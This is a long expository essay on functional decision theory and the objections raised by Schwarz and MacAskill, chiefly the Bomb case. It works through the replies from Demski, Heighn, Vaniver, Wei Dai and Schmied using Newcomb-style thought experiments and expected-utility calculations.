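# Defenses of functional decision theory against Schwarz and MacAskill

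## Functional decision theory and the case against it

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in 2017. A decision theory is a rule for choosing among acts when the agent is uncertain about the world. FDT and its main rivals all recommend the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values the agent places on the possible outcomes (their utilities), each weighted by the outcome's probability. They differ over which probabilities to use when the agent supposes that she takes a given act. The difference doesn't matter for most everyday choices, but it matters a great deal when somebody has predicted the choice, and the dispute over FDT is mostly about such cases. The philosophers Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill hold that FDT's recommendations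 are absurd in some of them, and that nobody has fully defined the theory. Writers on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the theory was developed, have been answering them since 2019.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to the standard case in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B. She has already made her prediction and left.

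Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that one should pick the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in B. If p is the probability that B is full, the expected payoff is p times $1,000,000 for taking only B and $1,000 more for taking both, whatever p is. So a follower of CDT takes both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves B empty, so the agent usually gets only $1,000.

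According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act with the highest expected utility, treating the act itself as evidence. Taking only B is excellent evidence that B is full, so its expected value is 99% of $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes is evidence that B is empty, and its expected value is $11,000. A follower of EDT therefore takes only B. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure, but their own probabilities give $990,000.)

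A follower of FDT does the same, and with the same two sums, but for a different reason. An agent's decision function is whatever procedure turns the agent's beliefs and goals into a choice. On FDT, the agent should pick the output of this function that would have the best results across everything that depends on the function. The predictor built an accurate model of the agent, so the procedure has in effect run twice, once in the predictor's model and once in the agent's head. If it yields "both", it yielded "both" in the model too, and B is probably empty.

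An old example shows why this is more than EDT under a new name. Imagine that a lesion in an artery causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking itself does no harm. A follower of EDT refrains, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. Followers of CDT and FDT smoke. The lesion, unlike the predictor, contains no model of anybody's reasoning, and refraining would do nothing about it. (Yudkowsky and Soares think the example badly confused and keep it for its history.)

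In a variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills B if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent sees two full boxes. A follower of CDT takes both, as before. This time a follower of EDT does too, because the million is already visible and leaving the $1,000 behind can't be evidence of anything better. A follower of FDT still takes only B.

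### The rule behind the choice

Yudkowsky and Soares write their rule, in slightly plainer notation, as

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Here x is what the agent has observed, P is a probability distribution over possible states of the world, and G is a graph of what depends on what. V is the utility of the outcome and E its expected value. The operator "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one node of the graph to a chosen value, updates the nodes downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

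The formula for CDT is similar but differs in two ways. First, a follower of CDT sets the node for her physical act, whereas a follower of FDT sets the node for the output of her decision function, which has arrows to both the act and the prediction. Second, a follower of CDT who sees a full box rules out every possibility in which the box is empty, whereas a follower of FDT rules out no possibilities and uses the observation only to determine which node to set, namely the one for her function's output on seeing a full box.

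In the transparent-box case, functional decision theory compares the expected payoffs of the function's possible outputs when the agent sees that box B is full. If the output is "only B", then 99 times in 100 the box is full and the agent gets $1 million. In the remaining case she finds B empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000, so the expected payoff is $990,010. If the output is "both", B is full only when the predictor errs, and the expected payoff is $11,000. Both calculations include cases where B is empty, although the agent can see that it is full.

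Subjunctive dependence, the relation between two systems whose behaviour depends on the same function, justifies the arrow from the function to the prediction. The agent and the predictor's model of her are like two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. If one shows 7336, you can be confident that the other does too, though no signal passes between them. Unless one has a fault, it makes no sense to imagine the sum coming out differently on only one of them. The smoker's lesion is more like a calculator's colour. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would have left the one in Tokyo pink.

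Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this approach has a drawback. A function's output is logically necessary, so supposing that one's own function gave a different output means supposing something impossible, such as 6288 plus 1048 equalling 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general account of how to reason from such suppositions. They also have no method for finding the right graph, which they take as given.

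Wei Dai first described updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of functional decision theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* in 2009. In UDT, the agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns a choice to every observation she might make. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected utility under the prior, the probabilities that describe the problem before the agent observes anything.

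Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for leaving behind the visible $1,000 is that agents who do so get rich, because the predictor fills box B for them and leaves it empty for the others. Even a follower of CDT, if warned in advance about the transparent boxes, would sign a binding promise to take only B. They argue that if making the promise is rational, so is acting as though one had made it.

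They accept that this will sometimes go badly. In one of their cases, a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens a disclosure that would cost the victim $1,000,000. The blackmailer targets only people she predicts will pay, but 0.09% of the time she wrongly predicts payment. Refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so a follower of FDT refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter and knowing that the blackmailer's prediction was wrong.

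### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known example, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), involves two open boxes, Left and Right, of which you must take one. Left contains a live bomb. If you take Left, the bomb will go off and you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs you $100.

A long-dead predictor predicted your choice by running a simulation of you. She put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and you have a happy life. You know that you will never meet another agent or face another predicted choice.

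Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100, but a follower of FDT takes Left. She reasons that if her function had output "Left", the simulation would have too, so the predictor would have planted no bomb and she would have kept her $100, with only a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of disaster.

The reasoning works only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb in Left, which MacAskill's wording doesn't specify. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a July 2026 restatement, specifies that the prediction is about what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

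MacAskill bases his case on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, not on how awful the advice sounds. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff.

1. The boxes are open, so the agent knows the state of the world. There is a bomb in Left.
2. She knows the payoffs too. Left means burning to death, and Right means living on with $100 less.
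3. Right has the higher payoff, so by Guaranteed Payoffs she should take Right.
4. FDT has her take Left, because it scores Left by what would happen if there were no bomb, and she knows that there is one.

Strictly speaking, FDT already violates the principle in the transparent boxes case. An agent who sees two full boxes knows that taking both pays $1,001,000, but a follower of FDT takes only one and gets $1,000,000. A defender can reply that she still gets a million dollars. No similar reply is available in Bomb, because the agent who follows FDT's advice dies, and any good her disposition does is in situations that she knows did not occur.

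The principle is also a minimal requirement. Expected utility is a tool for handling uncertainty, and MacAskill argues that nobody needs it to see what to do when nothing is uncertain. His odd stipulations about the empty universe also remove every ordinary reason for an apparently foolish act, such as keeping up a reputation or impressing the next predictor. He judges FDT's advice in this case much more implausible than the worst advice that CDT or EDT gives anywhere.

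One could object that a careful reasoner is never certain of anything she sees, so Guaranteed Payoffs never applies. MacAskill answers that you are certain of any proposition that is part of your evidence, and that very similar principles could be written for agents who are only nearly certain. He doesn't write one out, but allowing for near certainty changes little. Suppose you value your life at $10 million and allow that your eyes and the note may both be misleading you. Left then has the lower expected cost only if the chance of a bomb, after you have looked, is below 1 in 100,000, and ordinary doubt about a bomb in an open box would not bring the chance close to that low.

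The words "after you have looked" matter because a follower of FDT doesn't score her options by the probabilities she has at that point. She will therefore reject the near-certainty principle along with the original. This makes the objection about certainty secondary, and she still has to give MacAskill a reason for setting aside what she can see.

The reply that agents who take Left do better overall is not enough, because MacAskill assesses agents as well as acts and thinks the two assessments can differ. Perhaps it is best to be someone who never gives in to blackmail, even though the right act, once the letter has arrived, is to pay. A follower of CDT can accept both claims. In Bomb, she can likewise grant that it was good to be disposed to take Left without granting that anyone should now take it.

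MacAskill also says that without an account of those impossible suppositions, FDT is less a decision theory than "a promissory note", and he doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical systems compute the same function. Neither critic accepts that FDT clearly gets its followers more utility. Yudkowsky and Soares limit that claim to fair problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do and not on which theory she holds, but they have no formal definition of a fair problem. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz also finds "insane recommendations" in cases that don't involve a bomb, such as the advice not to pay a blackmailer $1 to escape ruin.

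### The course of the exchange

Yudkowsky and Soares's paper was released online on 13 October 2017, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. Schwarz refereed it for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected it, and in 2018 he posted his objections on his blog. By January 2019, a LessWrong commenter was defending the theory against him. MacAskill posted his critique on LessWrong in September 2019 and drew long replies in the comments. Levinstein and Soares (2020) then made a case for FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

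The most persistent defender has been a LessWrong writer who goes by Heighn. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn's answer to MacAskill, is dated 12 November 2021 on LessWrong, though people sometimes place it in 2022. The reply to Schwarz followed on 5 January 2022, and *Defending Functional Decision Theory* on 8 February. In September 2023 Heighn returned to Bomb in a debate with the blogger omnizoid, beginning with *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, and in August 2025 wrote that critiques of FDT often stem from confusion about problems like Newcomb's. On 29 June 2026 *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* again criticized FDT at length, and the restatement of FDT as a theory of commitment appeared nine days later.

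## Judging the choice by the policy behind it

Nobody in this dispute denies that a follower of FDT who sees the bomb and takes Left has given up her life to save $100. Her defenders mainly reply that her choice was part of a policy that was an excellent bet. Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, made this argument most carefully, in comments under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He regards FDT as an umbrella term for several related theories and UDT as the clearest of them. He ranks policies as UDT does, by their expected utility under the prior, and judges each choice by the policy it belongs to. He calls this standard prior-optimality.

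### The price of each policy

Suppose burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars, and let e be the predictor's error rate, 10⁻²⁴. Assume the predictor predicted what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. An agent who finds Left empty will take it, since it's free, so her policy depends only on what she would do if she saw a bomb.

| On seeing a bomb, she takes | If the predictor is right | If the predictor errs | Average cost |
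|---|---|---|---|
| Left | No bomb, and she pays nothing | A bomb, and she loses D | eD |
| Right | A bomb, and she pays $100 | No bomb, and she pays nothing | $100 × (1 − e) |

Left is the cheaper policy as long as D, the dollar value she places on her life, is below about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. If she values her life at $10 million, Left costs her 10⁻¹⁷ dollars on average, and Right costs her almost exactly $100.

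If we count only the possibilities in which the bomb is there, as the agent can see it is, taking Left means a loss of D and taking Right means a loss of $100, so Right is much better. The arithmetic is correct in both calculations. MacAskill thinks an agent who can see the bomb should compare D with $100, while Demski thinks she should still compare eD with $100 × (1 − e).

The case for Left requires the predictor to have a low error rate for people who would take Left, not just a low error rate overall. If hardly anyone would take Left and the predictor guesses "Right" for everybody, she will have a superb record, but every Left-taker will find a bomb. With a life worth $10 million, Left is the better policy only if the predictor mistakes fewer than about 1 in 100,000 Left-takers for Right-takers. MacAskill's predictor runs a simulation, which presumably works as well on Left-takers as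 on anyone else, so the defenders can fairly assume that her tiny error rate applies to Left-takers too. An agent who knew only her track record couldn't assume this.

One commenter suspected that the horror of the example was influencing people's judgment too much. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and perhaps making the predictor less reliable. With an error rate of 1%, Left then costs an average of $10 and Right an average of $99. Knowingly taking a $1,000 fine to avoid a $100 fee seems much less mad than choosing to burn to death, but it still violates Guaranteed Payoffs. So the disagreement doesn't depend on the bomb, though the bomb probably causes some of the outrage.

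### Planes, gamblers and a coin

Heighn's *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* relies on the same calculation. Heighn grants that the agent could save her life by paying $100, but answers that someone whose theory makes her a Left-taker "virtually never" encounters the bomb. Heighn also borrows a comparison from Vaniver, a MIRI employee who commented on MacAskill's essay. Vaniver wrote that condemning Left-takers because of Bomb is like calling the victims of a plane crash morons for having boarded.

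This isn't quite fair to MacAskill. The passengers boarded before anyone knew that the plane would crash, but the agent in Bomb takes Left when she can already see the bomb, which is more like boarding a plane whose wing is on fire. Demski's own comparison is to a gambler who loses at odds of a trillion trillion to one and then complains that the bet was irrational. It has the same weakness, because the gambler has no choice left to make.

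Vaniver's other example is better because the choice in it does come after the result. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin. If you call it correctly, you can demand $2. If you call it wrongly, you owe $1, but nobody can make you pay. The predictor will pay the $2 only if she predicted that you would have paid after losing. You call heads, the coin lands tails, and you have to choose whether to pay.

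Under MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs principle, you should keep your dollar, since you know you have lost and paying gains you nothing. But people who pay make 50 cents per bet on average, while people who don't pay make nothing. Vaniver complains that the principle stops an agent from cooperating with herself across the ways the coin might have landed.

Many readers will feel some pull towards paying here that they don't feel towards the bomb. But the example doesn't show that a reader who feels no pull is mistaken. Vaniver more or less concedes this, saying that the jump from considering only a choice's effects to considering everything connected with it needs a justification, and that the case made so far is less compelling than it should be.

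### How the agent came to be there

Demski offers something like a justification. MacAskill describes Bomb from the point of view of someone who already knows where the bomb is, but Demski wants to start earlier. He thinks a decision problem should always come with a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". He also thinks we should judge agents by how well they deal with the whole construction. In Bomb, the construction consists of the predictor, her method and her error rate, and it supplies the probabilities in the table above.

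This makes FDT's advice less reckless than it sounds. If somebody puts a bomb in one box and charges $100 for the other, with no predictor involved, a follower of FDT pays the $100. Followers of CDT and EDT would regard that as the same problem as Bomb, since they look only at what they now know, but Demski considers it a radically different problem. And if the predictor never errs, it is impossible to construct a scenario in which someone who takes Left faces a bomb.

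A critic can accept the requirement and still take Right. MacAskill did specify how the agent came to face the bomb, but he thinks this history no longer matters once she is looking at it. People also end up in predicaments without knowing how they got there, and they still need advice.

Demski restates his standard in terms of game theory. An extensive-form game is a tree whose branches are the moves of the players and of chance. When there is only one player, a strategy specifies a move for every situation she might reach, and the optimal strategy is the one with the best average result from the start of the tree. Game theorists often add a condition called subgame optimality, which requires the remaining moves to be the best ones from every point in the tree. CDT's advice in Bomb comes from applying this condition, and Demski describes UDT as what you get by dropping it.

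In an ordinary one-player game it makes no difference whether you require subgame optimality, because a strategy that is best from the start is also best at every point the player has any chance of reaching. Bomb is different because the player's move on seeing a bomb affects how likely she is to see one. Demski's version makes the policy standard exact without supposing impossible arithmetic, but he admits that it doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about logic. It also gives a defender of CDT no reason to give up subgame optimality once she has reached the one point in the tree where doing so will kill her.

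### Parfit's hitchhiker

Several commenters thought a well-known case refutes Guaranteed Payoffs outright. In it, you are dying in the desert with no money on you. A driver who is very good at predicting people will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him $1,000 when you get there. He drives you to town, where you are safe and he cannot make you pay.

Everything is certain at this point, and paying leaves you $1,000 worse off, so under Guaranteed Payoffs you shouldn't pay. But suppose the driver is right 99% of the time and your life is worth $10 million to you. On average, people who would pay lose about $101,000, nearly all of it from the 1% of cases in which he misjudges them and drives off, while people who wouldn't pay lose $9.9 million. If it is rational to pay, Guaranteed Payoffs is false, and MacAskill can't use it against FDT in Bomb.

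Another commenter gave an example without a predictor. An innocent suspect does best to say that she is innocent. But if she always says so when it's true, her silence on any other occasion amounts to a confession. If she wants her silence to reveal nothing, she has to stay silent even when she is innocent and saying so would help her. In this example, though, a follower of CDT may also have an ordinary reason to stay silent, since silence today can affect how people read her silence next year.

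The agent stranded in the desert can agree with nearly everything the defenders say. She wants to be someone who pays, and if she could make herself pay by signing a contract or taking a pill, she would do it before the driver looked at her. Schwarz writes in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that an agent who binds herself turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. He is discussing agents who bind themselves to take one box, and he accepts, at least for argument's sake, that ideally rational agents would do this if they knew about the problem before the prediction. They would then take one box without deciding to, because they would no longer be deciding anything.

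The same goes for the hitchhiker. If she is bound to pay, she pays and lives without violating Guaranteed Payoffs, because the principle applies only to decisions. If she still has a choice when she reaches town, a consistent follower of CDT will say that she should keep the money. That is uncomfortable to say when the driver has just rescued her, but the discomfort may come from gratitude or from the wrongness of cheating him, and neither is part of the problem as stated. The case therefore counts against Guaranteed Payoffs only for readers who already think that paying is the rational *decision*. Many do, and they have reason to distrust the principle as a constraint on every decision theory. Taking the bomb is a further step, because the agent in Bomb dies as a result of her policy, whereas the hitchhiker is alive because she is disposed to pay.

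### The sandwich objection

MacAskill saw Demski's standard in draft and thought it failed in much simpler cases. Suppose you are choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. Your prior was that you prefer avocado, but you have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. MacAskill argued that avocado has the higher expected utility under your prior and that a follower of FDT would have to take it, even though you should obviously take the hummus.

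Demski answered that a policy can respond to what the agent learns, so the agent can choose the policy "take whichever I turn out to like". Suppose your prior gave avocado a 70% chance of being your favourite, and your favourite is worth 10 to you and the other sandwich 6. Always taking avocado is worth 8.8 on average, while taking whichever you turn out to like is worth 10. So even judged by your prior, you should act on what you have learned and eat the hummus.

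This answer succeeds, and it also shows where the two sides disagree. Deciding by the prior and deciding by current evidence lead to the same choice whenever your response to an observation affects only what happens afterward. The sandwich case meets this condition because nobody is predicting what you will eat. The condition fails in Bomb, where what you would do on seeing the bomb affects whether you see it, and in Vaniver's bet, where what you would do after losing affects what you collect after winning. So in nearly all of life a follower of FDT can act on what she sees like anybody else, and MacAskill needs examples with predictors to make her look foolish.

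The answer doesn't address his other complaint. Even if the prior-based standard is coherent, he finds it strange that Yudkowsky and Soares never mention it in their paper, and he doesn't see why anyone should rank decision theories by it. Demski explains the omission by saying that the paper focused on harder cases, where uncertainty about logic makes it unclear what the expected utility under the prior is.

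### Right acts and good procedures

This discussion relies on a distinction MacAskill takes from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes acts right or wrong, and a decision procedure, the method someone uses to decide what to do. In chess, checkmate wins the game, but a player who thought only about checkmate would lose to one who followed rules of thumb such as not bringing her queen out early. Likewise, a utilitarian may do more good by keeping promises without calculating, and some people would do less good if they learned that utilitarianism was true.

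CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness for acts. MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares, in arguing that followers of FDT get more utility, are mostly looking for the best decision procedure, and that FDT is therefore "not playing the same game". He proposes to keep what is good in FDT by applying CDT to everything. On this "global" version of CDT, the right act is the one with the best expected effects, and the same test applies to dispositions, rules and what sort of person to be. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. There it may be right to defect and also right to be a cooperative person, if other people can tell what sort of person you are.

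Heighn accepts the description of FDT but doesn't count it against the theory. Heighn thinks the point is to have a theory that produces the most utility over an agent's lifetime, even if it gives "weird" advice about particular acts, and that it doesn't matter that CDT and EDT may have been invented for a different purpose. But Heighn also calls the weird advice correct. If "correct" means "what the best procedure outputs", MacAskill could agree that taking Left is correct and still say that the agent shouldn't do it.

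Demski argues for the connection that Heighn takes for granted. Suppose followers of the different theories could choose which procedure to install for problems they will face later. In many of the cases that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, followers of CDT and EDT would replace their own theory with FDT, while a follower of FDT would keep it. Demski thinks that the best procedures should follow the best policies, and that the best policies should take the best acts. In his view, MacAskill's careful separation of procedures, policies and acts clarifies this argument but doesn't block it.

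Followers of CDT would pay to stop following it, which is awkward for the theory, but this doesn't support taking Left in Bomb. A follower of CDT picks a procedure for its effects, and the predictor in Bomb is long dead, so the procedure she chooses today can't affect what is in the box. She would have had a reason to choose one that takes Left only before the prediction. Followers of FDT are content with it, but this doesn't prove much because they are judging it by its own standard. Demski claims only that CDT and EDT clearly fail to endorse themselves, and leaves open whether FDT fully succeeds.

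Demski asserts the remaining step, from "this is the best policy" to "this is the right act", and followers of global CDT deny it. He has shown that one who faces the bomb has to say that the best sort of person would now do the wrong thing. But utilitarians have long said the same sort of thing about promise-keeping without contradicting themselves. MacAskill hasn't derived his side from neutral premises either, because Guaranteed Payoffs already assumes that acts should be judged by what the agent now knows. Since neither side has a decisive argument, it seems reasonable to give some weight to the intuitive judgement that one shouldn't take the bomb, which favours MacAskill.

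### Commitment theory

In July 2026 Elias Schmied tried to get around the impasse by giving up the word "rational". *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* starts from the idea, which everybody accepts, that committing yourself in advance often helps. Schmied proposes making a "great commitment" now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to.

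Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver in the desert and takes Left in Bomb, as a follower of FDT does. (In Schmied's version, Right holds a glitter bomb, so taking it means hours of cleaning instead of losing $100.) She thinks that her past self would have accepted a one in a trillion trillion risk to avoid the cleaning, and that backing out would betray that self. She doesn't tell herself that burning to death is the rational choice, or that she is changing the past. Schmied's agent weeps and reaches for Right, but can't bring herself to take it.

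MacAskill's global CDT already allows for good dispositions that produce bad acts, so Schmied has to explain what the new theory adds. One of Schmied's complaints is that global CDT is inelegant. It evaluates personalities, rules and dispositions one by one, whereas Schmied wants to preserve the sense that there is a single insight, which is to act as you would have precommitted to act.

The more important complaint concerns counterfactual mugging, a problem built like Vaniver's bet. A predictor asks you for money because a coin landed tails. If it had landed heads, she would have given you a larger sum, provided she had predicted that you would pay on tails. Suppose the coin was deterministic and could never have landed heads. Once you know this, a theory that updates on evidence gives heads no weight, even when you use it to evaluate your dispositions. If you hadn't already formed a disposition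 to pay, global CDT gives you no reason to form one now, which Schmied counts as a failure. MacAskill could reply that there is no reason to pay in that case, which would return them to their original disagreement.

The great commitment also covers more than the argument for it supports. Committing today can be worthwhile because of predictions that people have yet to make, but it can't affect a prediction made long ago, as in Bomb. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for humans because nobody has been predicting us in enough detail, and that is probably true outside thought experiments. Even for future predictions, which commitment is good depends on which predictors you will meet. Schwarz imagines a demon who puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for people who would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's problem. Everybody takes both boxes when they meet this demon, but those committed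 to taking one box in the original problem leave with $1,000 and the others with $1,001,000. Schmied can say that a good commitment would allow for such demons, but that leaves it rather vague what one has committed to.

Wei Dai objected from the other direction in the comments. Dai saw no sense in conceding that we should make our future selves irrational before anyone had ruled out a more elegant account, on which we should always do what is rational. Dai considers finding that account a core goal of the project, and more important than making the project's advice easier to accept. Schmied replied that one could equally speak of two facets of rationality, and that the new framing was mainly meant to get people talking.

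Schmied regards commitment theory as only a starting point. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the introduction to Schmied's series of posts, states that the full LessWrong view makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, which Schmied goes on to defend. In the exchange under the July post, Schmied gave as an example the claim that what the person in Bomb sees is, in some sense, almost certainly not real.

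## How the prediction depends on the choice

The argument for taking Left has so far assumed that the simulated agent saw a bomb. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, apparently Wei Dai, works out what UDT (and presumably FDT) advises if she did and if she didn't.

### What the simulated agent saw

Suppose the simulated agent saw an empty Left box. She would have taken it because it was free, and a predictor who read the simulation correctly would have planted no bomb. So if there is a bomb, the predictor made a mistake, and the real agent's response to the bomb did not influence the prediction. In that one case out of 10²⁴, a policy of taking Right costs her $100, while a policy of taking Left kills her. UDT therefore takes Right, as CDT and EDT do, so MacAskill's case is not a counterexample.

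Suppose the simulated agent did see a bomb. The policy calculation then favours Left, but Dai thinks a version of MacAskill's argument works here. An agent looking at the bomb can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. If she is the simulation, she will vanish as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her. An agent who cares only about herself should therefore take Right, however small the chance that she is real.

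UDT can't represent an agent with such self-centred preferences, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't specify which person in it is the agent. In effect, UDT makes an agent altruistic towards her copies. Dai considers this a problem for applying the theory to humans, who plausibly have self-centred preferences of this kind, but not for AI systems, since nobody needs to build them with such preferences.

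Another commenter answered that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai replied that she could say, "Well, no binding commitment was in fact made," and take Right. Dai didn't know how to answer her unless somebody could show that her preferences were mistaken. The other commenter agreed that Right would be rational for her. This is a substantial concession because the person in MacAskill's example, alone in the universe and about to burn, is probably selfish in this way.

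### Could she be the simulation?

Heighn uses the same uncertainty to defend Left in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*. MacAskill wrote that a follower of FDT takes Left "in the full knowledge" that she will burn. Heighn denies that she knows this. The simulated agent sees everything relevant that the real agent sees, because if either could tell which she was, she might choose differently, and the simulation would no longer reliably predict the real agent's choice. When the simulated agent takes Left, nobody burns, and the real agent finds the box empty and keeps her $100.

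Heighn illustrates this with a case called Identical Rooms. You wake up in a white room. Omega, the usual name for a predictor on LessWrong, has flipped a fair coin and put you in one of two identical rooms according to the result, which you don't know. You can take or leave a box that holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking it is worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), so you should take it. Heighn then asks whether you should take it if the coin landed tails, and calls this the wrong question because you can't know that it did. In Heighn's view, MacAskill asks the same wrong question about the bomb.

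Heighn is right about the odds, at least for people who would take Left. The simulated agent always sees a bomb, but the real one sees it only if the predictor predicted Right. For someone who would take Left, the predictor makes that mistake once in 10²⁴ cases, so if she sees a bomb she is almost certainly the simulation. Someone who would take Right almost always sees the bomb in reality too, so her chances of being the simulation are about even. The reassurance is odd, though, because an agent has it only if she will take Left.

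Identical Rooms also omits the feature of Bomb that leads Dai's selfish agent to take Right. In Bomb, the simulated agent gets nothing and her choice benefits somebody who exists later, whereas in Identical Rooms whoever takes the box collects the money or pays the fine. Heighn answers that you are both the simulated agent and the later one, at different times, but a selfish agent needn't accept that.

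A commenter under Heighn's post asked what happens if the predictor deduces your choice by analysing your brain instead of running a simulation. FDT still seems to recommend Left, since the prediction still depends on your decision function. But in this case you can't be a simulation, so you know that the bomb in front of you is real. Someone else asked whether FDT needs the agent to wonder if she is in a simulation, and was correctly told that it doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula sets the output of a function and doesn't specify which copy of the agent is deciding. So Heighn's argument makes Left look sensible in one version of Bomb, but FDT also recommends Left in versions where the argument doesn't apply.

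A commenter on MacAskill's essay suggested that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person is itself conscious, but that's a lot to assume in order to defend the theory's advice. A commenter under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* tried to defend it without relying on simulations. If somebody asks how you would react to the sky turning green, the "you" in the question sees a green sky, but it doesn't follow that the sky is green. Likewise, a predictor can work out how you would respond to a bomb that never exists, so seeing a bomb doesn't prove that there is one. Another reader objected that if something is happening to him, it is real by definition. This objection seems stronger, because the agent who has to choose a box exists, even though a description of someone seeing a bomb may describe nobody.

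The defenders disagree about how much the simulation matters. One commenter, apparently Stuart Armstrong, recommends Left if the predictor simulated you reading her note, because you are then almost certainly the simulation, but Right if she didn't simulate you and you know that she predicted Right. Vaniver regards the simulation as merely a realistic way to make the prediction depend on the decision, which suggests that any other way would do. FDT as published doesn't require a simulation either, so its defenders have to justify taking a bomb that the agent knows is real.

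### The trouble with the note

The predictor's note causes a separate problem. Suppose an agent always does the opposite of the prediction in the note, taking Left on reading "I predicted Right" and Right on reading "I predicted Left". A predictor who always leaves a truthful note will be wrong about this agent every time, so she can't be both truthful and nearly infallible.

A commenter under Heighn's 2025 post worked out how rare truthful notes would have to be. Suppose the predictor leaves a note with probability n, whatever she has predicted, and a note is truthful with probability t. The contrary agent makes her wrong at least nt of the time, so nt can't exceed 10⁻²⁴. Either she hardly ever leaves a note or her notes are nearly always lies. The commenter also pointed out that the agent has eight policies to compare instead of two, since the agent may find no note, a note saying "Left"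 or a note saying "Right". On this view, MacAskill did the calculation for a simpler problem, and FDT would advise Right in almost every version with a note.

The last step doesn't follow. An agent who takes Left whatever the note says is easy to predict. Even if the prediction takes the note into account, always taking Left still has by far the lower expected loss, so FDT prefers Left.

The case also has a simple repair, in which the predictor considers only what the agent would do on reading a note that says the predictor has predicted Right and planted a bomb. If the agent would take Right, the predictor plants the bomb and leaves the note. If the agent would take Left, the predictor does neither. The contrary agent then finds an empty box and no note, and the prediction about her was correct. The version of Bomb in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* avoids the problem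 in much the same way. MacAskill's objection still applies after his wording is repaired.

### Predictors who know less

All of this assumes a predictor who has modelled the agent's reasoning. MacAskill points out that people can be predicted in much cruder ways. Scots might tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English both, in which case the predictor could look only at nationality. She could also know how you have acted before, or have painted a box your favourite colour. She doesn't need to be very accurate either. With $1,000 in one box and a possible $1 million in the other, a follower of EDT takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

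A predictor who checks passports isn't running your decision function, so FDT apparently treats her prediction like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill objects that the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her prediction. If FDT recommends one box only for a few special predictors, it has lost much of its motivation.

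Heighn accepts that FDT takes both boxes here and doesn't care what originally motivated it, since taking both boxes is the right answer. The same view appears in the comment apparently by Armstrong. Vaniver says the answer depends on whether the predictor uses features you can control by deciding. Nationality isn't such a feature, since an English person can't become Scottish by leaving the $1,000.

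The defenders are right about the case, but it weakens a favourite slogan, "People who take one box get rich." Suppose there are equal numbers of Scots and English, and 90% of the Scots take one box but only 10% of the English do. The predictor fills the box for every Scot and nobody else. People who take one box then average $900,000, and people who take both average $101,000. Yet everyone, Scottish or English, would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so the slogan is true here but gives no reason to take one box. The defenders need the narrower claim that people get rich *because* the prediction depends on their choice, and FDT has no general method for finding out whether it does.

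Demski is less comfortable than Heighn. He agrees that FDT seems to take both boxes more often than one would like, and he isn't sure that nationality is irrelevant. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale is part of the reason you take both boxes. If you had taken one box, those 10% might have done so too. This probably wouldn't change what the predictor expects of Scots in general, but it might. The prize is so large that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing her guess would justify giving up the $1,000. In this example the prediction depends on your choice to some degree, whereas Heighn treats dependence as all or nothing.

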